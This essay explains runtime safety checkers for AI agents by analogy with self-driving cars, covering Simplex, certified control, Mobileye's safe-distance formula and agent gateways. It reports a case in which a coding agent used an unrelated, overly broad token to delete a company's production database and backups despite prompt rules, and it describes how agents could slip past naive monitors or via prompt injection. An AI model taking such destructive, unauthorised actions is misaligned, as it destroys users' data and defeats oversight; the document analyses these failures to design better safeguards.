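# Runtime safety constraints for deployed AI agents, and what self-driving cars teach about them

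## AI agents, self-driving cars and the idea of a runtime constraint

A runtime constraint is a limit on an AI system's behaviour that a component checks and enforces while the system operates. This component is separate from the model that chooses the system's actions. The speed limiter on a lorry is a simple mechanical equivalent. Above a set speed, the engine stops responding to the pedal, however hard the driver presses it.

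Engineers who build self-driving cars have worked on such limits for years, because the driving software contains neural networks whose behavior nobody can check in advance for every stretch of road. Builders of AI agents now have a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that runs in a loop in which the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result informs the next choice. The tools may run code, browse the web, send messages or spend money. Since a bad choice can now delete a database rather than just produce bad text, researchers have looked to the car industry for methods.

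### Two loops

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a small language for writing rules that agents must obey, gives one formal description of the agent loop. A user gives an instruction, u. At each step i the agent is in a state sᵢ, roughly everything the model has to go on at that moment. A policy, Δ, maps the instruction and the state to an action, aᵢ = Δ(u, sᵢ). Carrying out the action produces an observation, such as an error message or the text of a web page, which updates the state to sᵢ₊₁, and the loop repeats. A complete run is a chain of states joined by actions, s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, which *AGENTSPEC* calls a trajectory. If the instruction is to repair a failing test in a program, the first action might list the files, the second open one of them, and the fortieth change a line.

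Textbooks usually describe the driving loop as sense, plan, act. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that estimates the positions and movements of other vehicles and pedestrians, and where the road is. Planning software picks a path and a speed for the next few seconds. The steering, motor and brakes carry out the first fraction of a second of that plan, and the loop starts again with fresh sensor data. The parts correspond fairly well to those of an AI agent. The destination is the instruction, the sensor readings are the observation, the estimate of the surroundings is the state, and a turn of the wheel is the action. However, a car repeats its loop many times a second and cannot pause it in moving traffic, while an agent can usually sit idle between actions without harm.

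The controller is the component that chooses actions, such as the driving policy in a car or the language model in an agent. In both cases it is wholly or largely learned. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs look right on the training data, and engineers cannot read those weights as a list of rules to find out, for example, how a car will respond to a mattress lying in the road at dusk. Testing helps, but it covers only a sample of the situations the controller may meet. Agents add a further complication because the model generates its plan stochastically and the plan may be open-ended, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) states in its verification problem. The same request can therefore lead to different actions on different days.

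As McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) recount in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, safety engineering developed around failures such as a sticking valve or a burnt-out resistor, and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. That assumption does not hold for autonomous systems, because a learned controller can choose a dangerous action even when every part is working. Safety engineers now also have to ask whether the intended function is itself safe.

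### Monitors, enforcement and what a constraint is not

Nobody can check the controller for every situation beforehand, but it may still be possible to check each action when it comes up. This requires a monitor and enforcement. The monitor watches the system and assesses whether it is violating a constraint or is about to. Enforcement is the response to that assessment, which can be to block, alter or replace the action, pause the system or ask a person.

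Wang and colleagues write the check as a function of the trajectory so far and the agent's next planned action. If the two together amount to a potential violation, a different action replaces the planned one. The trajectory matters because steps that are legitimate alone can be harmful in sequence. An agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends an email may have leaked the passwords, but a monitor that looked at each action alone would pass both. Their language offers four kinds of enforcement: the user inspects and confirms the action, a language model re-examines the step, a predefined action runs, or the agent stops.

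The safety envelope is the set of states or actions within which the controller may operate freely. For a car, it might be every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still brake in time. For an agent, it might be reading or writing any file inside one project folder. Designers like the idea because they no longer have to show that every choice the controller makes is good, as long as they can show that the boundary holds. They can also use a separate, simpler program to enforce the boundary.

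Someone still has to set the limits that a runtime constraint enforces. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of agent safety, divide the work into specification (stating the limit in a form a machine can test), verification (checking whether the agent's plan respects it) and enforcement (acting when it does not). Verification can happen before, during or after execution. They judge runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing limits on agents, but they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. They found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. They give seven of the review's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating they use, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

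Developers have other ways to limit what a system does, and it is easy to run them together with runtime constraints.

Training changes the controller itself. Training a language model on examples of careful behaviour makes careless actions rarer, sometimes much rarer. But if the model still chooses a careless action, training can't stop the tool from running the command.

Testing before release gives people evidence for deciding whether to deploy a controller, but it does not affect any particular action the controller takes afterward. Test results also describe the system as it was when tested, which is less reassuring for agents than for most machines. McDermid and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI models change quickly and that users can adapt them after deployment, whereas traditional safety engineering focused its scrutiny on a single decision to deploy.

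Instructions in the prompt, the text a developer or user gives the model at the start, are what people most often mistake for runtime constraints. An instruction such as "Never delete anything outside the project folder" is present while the system runs, but it is an input to the controller. The model processes it along with the rest of its input, including any web page or document it has opened, and then chooses an action. The action usually complies, but nothing outside the model enforces the instruction. An attacker who can plant text in one of those documents can try to make the model disregard it, a technique known as prompt injection. The same rule becomes a runtime constraint once a separate program checks the path in each deletion command and refuses those that point outside the folder.

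The line is not perfectly sharp. A language model can count as a monitor if it is separate from the model that chose the action. The self-examination option in *AGENTSPEC* is a borderline case, because a rule outside the agent triggers the check but a language model, possibly the same one that planned the step, judges whether to proceed. The value of such a check depends on whether the planning and the check tend to go wrong on the same steps.

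### A lane change and a deleted directory

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) behind a slow lorry, and its controller plans a move into the left lane. Another car in that lane is 40 metres behind, travelling at 33 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 8 metres every second, so if nobody brakes it will be gone in five seconds, about as long as an unhurried lane change takes.

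Before a lane change begins, a monitor can check whether the gaps ahead and behind are as large as the speeds require, whether the lane marking permits crossing, and whether the sensors that cover the left side are working. A separate program can do all of this from the measured positions and speeds without knowing why the controller wanted to change lanes. It has to repeat the checks on every cycle until the manoeuvre ends, because the other driver may speed up halfway through. Each check must finish within a fraction of a second, so there is no time to ask a person.

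If the check fails, the obvious alternative is to stay in lane and slow down behind the lorry, which requires the car to have kept enough distance to do so. Once the car is halfway across the line, staying in lane is no longer a safe option. The system then has to either complete the move or go back, and it needs to have worked out beforehand that at least one of the two will remain possible. Every check of this kind also depends on sensor data, so if the sensors have missed a motorcycle, the lane change will pass the check.

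Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the folders, finds one named "old_results", and plans to run "rm -r old_results", which on most systems deletes the folder and its contents without moving them to a recycle bin.

A program can look for destructive commands, and *AGENTSPEC* includes a test for them, with "rm" as the example. The same language has a test for whether a car's distance to an obstacle is at or below a given number, so one form of rule serves both systems. A program can also check where the path really leads, whether the folder is inside the area the user has opened to the agent, and whether a backup exists. These checks fit naturally after the model produces the command and before the tool runs it. The software that runs the agent's loop, the operating system through its file permissions, a second language model, or the user could do the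 checking.

The agent's position is in some ways easier than the car's. The folder will still be there in ten minutes, so the system can wait for a person's answer. It can also easily move the folder to a holding area, or refuse the command and return the refusal to the agent as its next observation, after which the agent will plan something else. Even a check after the event can be useful if there is a backup to restore from, whereas a collision can't be undone.

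In other ways it is harder. The agent could delete the same folder with a different command, or write a short program that removes the files one at a time, and a monitor that checks for "rm" would miss both. File permissions work better here because the operating system applies them however the deletion is requested. But permissions specify who may delete a folder, while the user cares whether the folder matters. "Old_results" might hold leftovers, or it might hold the only copy of two years of measurements. A distance of 40 metres means much the same on any road, but the harm in deleting a folder depends on what its contents are worth to somebody, which no sensor measures and a monitor may have no way of finding out.

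### The position at the end of 2026

AI agents and self-driving cars are both now in ordinary use. Agents often complete long programming tasks with little supervision, and companies also use them in healthcare and customer service. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several countries. The largest American service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, up from the 400,000 that Waymo (2026) reported in February. That is still well short of the million a week that Waymo projected for the end of this year in its *2025 year in review* (2025). Waymo served 15 American cities at the end of October, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Its cars had covered 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June,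 according to Waymo's own figures.

Most of this activity is in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state's regulator to report 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. The cars still get human help. Over the third quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car about four times for every 100 rides. The cars are also kept off some roads they could physically drive on. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

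Other operators are harder to compare. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December but did not make clear whether the total includes miles under human supervision (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla's fleet has over 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced tracker. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had passed 390 million autonomous kilometres (about 240 million miles) by the end of October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's third-quarter results. The same report counts 30 cities for Apollo Go, which appears to include places such as London where it is still testing.

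The car industry has a long record of putting external limits on learned controllers, but it developed its methods for driving, and they may not all suit AI agents. A car has a handful of controls, and physics fixes how far it travels before it stops. An agent's next action can be any command or message that its tools accept, and its surroundings include text that somebody may have written to mislead it. Engineers assess a car for stated roads, speeds and weather, while developers of general-purpose AI models, as McDermid and colleagues observe, mostly assess the model's capabilities and pay less attention to where people will use it. Some driving methods may not need anything specific to roads, and those should transfer with modest changes, but others may rely on features of driving that agents lack.

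## A separate checker over a controller nobody can verify

The separate checker is older than self-driving cars and can be used in other kinds of systems. Engineers let a complicated controller run the system and give a second, much simpler component the power to overrule it. They can then concentrate their proofs and tests on the simple component.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but want the speed of a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast program behind a small verified component, which lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. The component then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program has overrun its time limit, the slow program sorts the items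 instead, so the final output is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

Commands to a machine are harder to check than lists, because often nobody can say whether a given movement of an aircraft rudder is correct. Sha therefore checks the state the command would lead to. If the system could still recover from that state, the command goes through, whether or not it was a good one.

### The Simplex architecture

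Sha set out this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The advanced controller performs well but comes without guarantees, while the safe controller is simple and conservative. A monitor switches between them using a rule that designers have to work out afresh for each system. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

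Most of the difficulty is in that rule. A car heading straight for a wall at speed v, with a maximum braking rate of a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the wall is a distance d away, the car can still stop only while v² ≤ 2ad. At 25 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, it needs 52 metres, so a monitor that waited until the car was about to touch the wall would act too late. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish the states that break no limit at present from the smaller set in which the backup controller can keep things that way. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has broken no limit yet, but the backup controller can't stop it in time. The monitor has to switch at the edge of the smaller set, with some margin for delay.

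For a complicated machine, engineers often cannot write that edge as a formula. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state on every cycle. It switches to the backup when the simulated run comes close to breaking a limit or does not end in a known safe state. The simulation gets less reliable the further ahead it runs.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so developers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. This makes the design attractive for neural networks. However, Hobbs and colleagues warn that a runtime check should add to some existing confidence in the advanced controller rather than substitute for it.

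### Aircraft first, then cars

The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. Sha says that when the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary one can keep stable.

In a fighter jet, the pilot is the controller nobody can verify. In May 2016 a student in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service for less than two years, predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Lockheed Martin's undated *Auto GCAS* lists 12 such saves involving 13 pilots.

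A sudden switch to a backup manoeuvre can ruin what the pilot was trying to do. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual approach on a modified F-16. Their software mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, giving the backup no weight in the middle of the safe region and more as the aircraft nears the edge. In 14 scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The design also allows for AI pilots, but a human piloted these flights.

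Koopman and Wagner (2016) proposed the same split for driving software in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. They called it a monitor/actuator pair, also known as doer/checker. The doer is the machine-learned software, which usually works but may sometimes be unsafe. With a dependable checker over it, a doer failure makes the car drive badly, but not necessarily dangerously. They thought it was still very hard to certify the learned algorithms themselves, but feasible to design the whole system so that existing software safety methods could cover it.

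This design is useful to the car industry because its functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, grades components by how rigorously engineers have assured them, and a learned motion planner can't easily get a grade. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) put an independent supervisor, which can be graded, over the planner so that the whole system can be approved. More recently, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses a Simplex-style loop as the runtime layer of its scheme.

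### The checker has to see the road too

All of these designs assume that the monitor has correct information about the system's state. This is reasonable for Auto GCAS, which looks up fixed terrain in a stored map. But a car's monitor relies on perception software to detect the lorry ahead, and that software typically contains large neural networks that nobody can verify either.

In *Certified Control*, work done mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Chow, Richmond and colleagues base their case against the classic monitor on this point. They ask for a monitor that is verifiable, honest and sound. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. An honest one intervenes only when the controller's proposed action would be a real risk. A sound one keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions, and prevents the crashes it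 can instead of merely softening them. The last two closely resemble Air Combat Command's requirements that Auto GCAS activate only when required and prevent ground collisions.

Snow shows why a car's monitor struggles to have all three. Lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes, so an empty road in a snowstorm appears full of small objects. Software that filters out the snow would make the monitor too complex to verify. A simple monitor could count the lidar points that show something close by. If it brakes only when most points do, it will miss a motorcycle, which blocks only a small share of them. If it brakes when a few do, it will also stop the car for snow.

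Chow and colleagues judge that products on the road have at most two of the three properties. Automatic emergency braking uses radar and a simple rule, but it may brake too late, so it is not generally sound. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving distances from the supplier Mobileye, can be honest and sound because it uses the car's full perception system, but that system is too complex to verify.

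Their alternative keeps the small monitor but removes perception from it. The main controller must submit a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action and, where necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensor units sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but cannot invent them. The monitor only checks whether the evidence is sufficient. As with Sha's sorting program, checking an answer takes little software, even though finding it may take very complex software.

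#### The lidar and lane tests

Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car. To drive straight ahead, the controller had to submit lidar points that covered the lane in front. Each point is physical evidence of a clear line between the sensor and whatever reflected the pulse, so enough closely spaced points rule out any obstacle above a certain width. One setting ruled out anything 90 centimetres wide or more at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour. That is enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A finer setting would require more points and more time. The monitor took tens of milliseconds to check a certificate.

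The team dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow. The controller left the confetti out of its certificate, and enough points remained for the monitor to accept it. The team then altered the controller so that it mistook thin plastic cables, standing in for fallen branches, for snow. The discarded points left gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificate. With this design, a controller that overlooks an obstacle produces weaker evidence, and the car stops. The monitor had 82 lines of code and the controller had 2,231. The controller used no machine learning.

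However, the monitor cannot identify what caused a gap in the points, so it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a fallen rock of the same size. It can also miss a thin horizontal object, such as a car-park barrier, that falls between the rows of the lidar scan.

Lane lines were harder to check. The controller submitted a certificate containing a camera image and the lane lines it had detected. The monitor checked that the two lines were parallel and about a lane's width apart, then that they matched bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong detections, all of which openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds. But the monitor also rejected certificates when paint had faded or queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a production car.

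A further version required lidar points to show that the lines lay on the ground. Some Teslas had steered towards concrete barriers, presumably because their software mistook a streak of reflected sunlight for a lane marking. The researchers imitated this by placing one of two strips of tape on a raised platform, and the monitor rejected it. In this version, though, the controller calculated where the ground was, and the monitor had to accept the result without checking it.

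These were hand-picked cases on a model car and on recordings. Chow and colleagues don't report how often the monitor intervened needlessly, so it is hard to say how far its interventions could be trusted in daily traffic. I think their diagnosis is stronger than their remedy.

### A rule in the prompt and a deleted database

Developers of AI agents often rely only on rules in the prompt, with no separate checker. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database this way in April 2026, as its founder describes in a post of 25 April (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

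The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. In an unrelated file it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains. The token turned out to permit nearly everything, and a single request to Railway's API deleted the live data and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

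When asked why, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text and doesn't establish the cause, but Crane confirms that the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's system prompt and the project's own instructions. One rule forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a web request, so a program that enforced the rule as worded would have allowed it.

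Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on some points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the interface the agent called deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane has confirmed the recovery.

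### Where to put an agent's checker

Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the systems the agent calls. Enforcement can also go in several other places.

| Place of the check | What it can examine | How a harmful action gets past |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Everything the model reads | The model chooses the action anyway |
| Agent framework (the code that runs the loop) | Tool name, arguments, conversation so far | A script does the work without calling the framework again |
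| Tool gateway | Each request to an outside service | The agent has another route to the network |
| Separate process | Whatever the framework sends it | The framework leaves out a fact or ignores the verdict |
| Operating system | Files, programs, network connections | The operation is permitted but its effect is harmful |

Checks near the bottom of the table are harder to avoid, but they have less information to work with. For example, an operating system can detect that a program has opened an encrypted connection to Railway, but it normally can't detect that the message inside deletes a volume.

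In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker argues for a gateway that applies fixed rules to every tool call. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose network controls block all traffic that doesn't go through the gateway. In Brooker's example, an agent may issue refunds only below 500, and the limit holds whatever the model has read, including an attacker's instructions. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells the products in the example.

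This guarantee is narrow, though. The gateway would allow a refund of 499 to the wrong customer, and then a second one. Brooker also mentions a stricter policy that limits each order to one refund, no larger than the purchase price. To enforce it, the gateway would need reliable records of prices and earlier refunds. The agent must also have no way to bypass the gateway. The PocketOS agent found its token on a user's own machine and could reach Railway directly.

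Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, in public preview, standardises the check. It defines eight points at which the software hosting an agent submits a description of the situation: when a session starts and ends, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. The checker returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to an approver, or transform the content, such as by blacking out part of it. If the checker hits an error, the verdict is deny. In one example, a rule forbids email to outside recipients, and the checker reads the address in the tool call before the email is sent.

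The checker keeps no memory between calls, so the host has to supply the history. Microsoft points out that a credential that is fine for posting a meeting summary becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document. If the host doesn't record that the agent read it, the checker will return the wrong verdict. The rules may also use the output of classifiers or language models as evidence. The same evidence always produces the same verdict, but the evidence may be wrong, just as a car can apply an exact distance rule to faulty perception data.

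Sha required that faults in the complex component be unable to corrupt the simple one. Agent software does not always meet this condition. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit that includes Microsoft's specification enforces its rules in Python code, not in the operating system's core. The toolkit's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers. Without that isolation, code that an agent writes might be able to alter the checker or its rules.

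Several agents working at once can break a limit together even when each action is allowed on its own. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that spend money at the same moment. Each purchase is within the rules, but the two together exceed a budget of $100,000. A checker can prevent this only if it tracks the shared total and reserves the money as it approves each purchase.

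### When the checker has to know what an action means

Simplex is worthwhile because the checker is much simpler than the controller. Brooker's refund limit easily meets that condition, since comparing two numbers takes one line of code, while understanding a customer's complaint may take a very large model.

Deleting a volume is different because, as with the "old_results" folder, the harm depends on the contents. Chow and colleagues' three properties are hard to combine here, much as they are in snow. A checker that refuses all deletions is verifiable, and sound for deletions, but it blocks a lot of legitimate work. A list of forbidden commands is just as verifiable but, like the test for "rm", not sound. A second language model could read the context and often tell test data from live data, but it would be about as hard to verify as the agent.

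Many developers choose the second model anyway. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents* criticises frameworks that ask a language model whether a change is acceptable and follow its recommendation, with no consequence if it is wrong. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a gate for agents' changes to cloud systems, acknowledges the limitation. Its gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement about what a change means remains probabilistic. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says that how to adapt Simplex to a language model's reasoning failures is still an open question.

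Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, arguing that no single layer of checking can be enough, however good it is, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In their example, a care robot has orders to visit three rooms. A checker can compare the plan with the orders and the house rules before the robot moves. But only later observation can reveal that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and only monitoring during the movement can show whether the robot keeps to a safe speed.

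The argument is persuasive against a single check before execution but weaker against a single component that checks repeatedly. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that one component could reproduce their three stages internally. Their last stage also concerns physical motion, which most software agents do not have. But the point about timing fits the PocketOS case. The text of the deletion request contained only an identifier for the volume, so a checker would have had to look up what depended on the volume.

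Such a lookup doesn't require any understanding of the task. Sha's monitor checks whether the system can recover from a command, not whether the command is right. For stored data, the equivalent check is whether somebody could restore it afterwards, and an ordinary program can determine that without any information about the data's value. Railway's 48-hour delay makes deletions recoverable, but a delay like that doesn't help once an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger.

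Certificates could let a simple checker verify more. Before deleting a volume, an agent might have to submit a signed record, either from the hosting provider showing that only the test environment uses the volume, or from a backup service showing that a recent copy exists elsewhere. The agent would find the record, and the checker would verify its signature, identifier and date. An agent that had only guessed would have no valid record to submit. This works only if a trustworthy system has recorded the relevant fact, as the lidar unit does for distance. Providers can record which programs use a volume and when somebody last copied it, but they have no record of whether the user wants to keep it.

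## Computing a safe distance: Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A safe distance from another vehicle is harder to calculate than one from a wall, because the other driver may brake, swerve or pull out at any moment. A monitor therefore has to assume something about what that driver will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of such assumptions, together with the distances that follow from them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at Mobileye.

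"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" first considers absolute safety, under which a car may take an action only if no crash can ever follow it. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot meet this standard, because nothing it does can rule out one of them driving into it. Every motorway with more than two lanes eventually leads to this position, so forbidding it would mean keeping the car parked.

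Human drivers don't meet this standard either. If a driver keeps to one lane and another driver swerves into them, people blame the one who swerved. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash, although it may still be in one. They prefer this to a statistical claim that the car is safer than a human driver, which they think would take far too many miles to prove. Their model tries to capture ordinary judgement about blame, not the law. A self-driving car with a green light shares responsibility for a crash with a car that runs a red light if it had time to stop but didn't.

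Mobileye argues that a model of blame should be both sound and useful. It is sound if people would agree whenever it clears the self-driving car, and useful if a car can obey it and still keep up with normal traffic. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a model that always blamed the self-driving car would never clear it wrongly, but no car could satisfy it.

RSS starts from four common-sense rules:

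1. Stay far enough behind the car in front to stop if it brakes suddenly.
2. Keep a safe distance from cars alongside, and leave them room to respond when changing lanes.
3. Respect right of way, but remember that other drivers give it and nobody may simply take it.
4. Be careful where something may be out of sight, such as a child behind a parked car.

Mobileye now lists a fifth rule, that the car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one. The car must do this even if it has to cross a lane line or break some other traffic rule.

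### The distance behind another car

The first rule becomes a formula once somebody specifies the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond and happens to be accelerating during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The safe distance is the gap at which the two cars end up just short of touching:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

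v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a_acc during that time, then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The formula adds the distance the rear car covers while responding and the distance it needs to brake, then subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

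Suppose both cars are moving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_acc = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake. By then it is travelling at 21 metres per second and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is about 40.4 metres.

That is almost exactly the distance the two-second rule gives at this speed. At higher speeds, the formula gives a longer distance than the rule because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 metres per second, the formula gives 79 metres and the two-second rule gives 60.

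The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The rear car will brake at 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| The rear car manages only 1 m/s², as on ice | 205.8 m |

The rear car's braking makes the largest difference. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes b_min as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, and gives 4 m/s² as an example value. On a dry road, a car that plans for comfortable braking can brake harder if another assumption turns out to be wrong. Suppose it keeps a gap of 40.4 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. The gap is then 5 metres too short. If the rear car still brakes at 4, it hits the stationary front car at about 6 metres per second. Braking at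 4.4 would have prevented the collision.

*ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing driving software, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. It considers this an advantage in a deployed car but a drawback when looking for near misses, so it uses distances closer to the physical limit instead. Hasuo mentions that the RSS distances can also be shortened by letting the car swerve as well as brake.

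The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, although they could in principle collide earlier. The proof rules this out by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. If the two cars reach the same speed while braking, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and a car that passes the check has room at both.

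### Blame time and proper response

Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise distance between them, which is normally harmless. RSS therefore calls a situation dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The safe sideways distance comes from a similar calculation, in which both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then stop drifting.

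The blame time is the last safe moment before a dangerous situation began. Each car's proper response, meaning what it has to do next, depends on which of the two distances was still safe at that moment. If the cars were in one lane and the gap between them became unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time, and then must brake at b_min or harder. The front car may brake, but no harder than b_max. If the cars were in separate lanes and one moved across, both have to stop moving towards each other.

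The lane change from the opening section shows the difference. The car is about to move left at 25 metres per second, in front of another car that is 40 metres back and travelling at 33. With the values used above, the safe distance is 122 metres. The gap is far too short, but this doesn't matter while the cars are in separate lanes. As the first car moves over, the sideways distance becomes unsafe too, and its proper response is to stop moving across. If it carries on and the other car hits it from behind, the car that changed lanes is responsible. The rear car must still try to avoid the crash by braking at a set minimum rate after the cut-in.

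Two cars can't collide if both respond properly. Cars that touch are too close both longitudinally and laterally, so every collision happens in a dangerous situation. Before that situation came a blame time, when at least one of the two distances was still safe. In the single-lane case, that distance was large enough for the rear car to respond as slowly and brake as gently as the rules permit while the front car braked as hard as they permit. If both cars stay within those limits, the gap can't reach zero. After any collision, at least one car must have broken the limits, and RSS holds each car that did so responsible.

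RSS sometimes assigns blame oddly. If the front driver brakes at 10 to avoid a child when the agreed limit, b_max, is 8, the front driver takes the blame. The rear car, which braked at 4 and could easily have managed 4.4, is not blamed under the 2017 definitions. Mobileye's fifth rule corrects this, since the rear car could have avoided the crash. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes a related problem, which is that RSS can blame a car for departing from its proper response even when the departure helped other road users.

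*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) formalizes RSS and includes a theorem that whoever follows the policy won't be responsible for an accident. This is nearly true by definition, since responsibility means failing to follow the policy. The result about two cars that both respond properly is more informative about what happens on the road. Roohi and colleagues also found that delays complicate the definitions. Two cars may determine different blame times for the same accident, and it is not obvious that every accident has a blame time.

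RSS is attractive for runtime monitoring because it lets a monitor assess future safety using only the current positions and speeds and the agreed limits. Hasuo shows how RSS fits the Simplex architecture, with the safe distance as the switching rule and the proper response as the safe controller.

However, each kind of situation needs its own rule and proof, and there are a great many kinds. A rule for following another car, for example, doesn't apply at a junction. Where no rule exists yet, Hasuo would leave the driving to the learned controller. Coverage can improve over time, because a correct proof stays correct and engineers can keep adding rules.

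### Ice, hills and worn brakes

The formula needs values for its variables, and *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how to obtain them. Koopman had earlier proposed the doer/checker split with Wagner. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and funded the research. The paper confirms the distance formula for common situations but finds cases that the formula misses.

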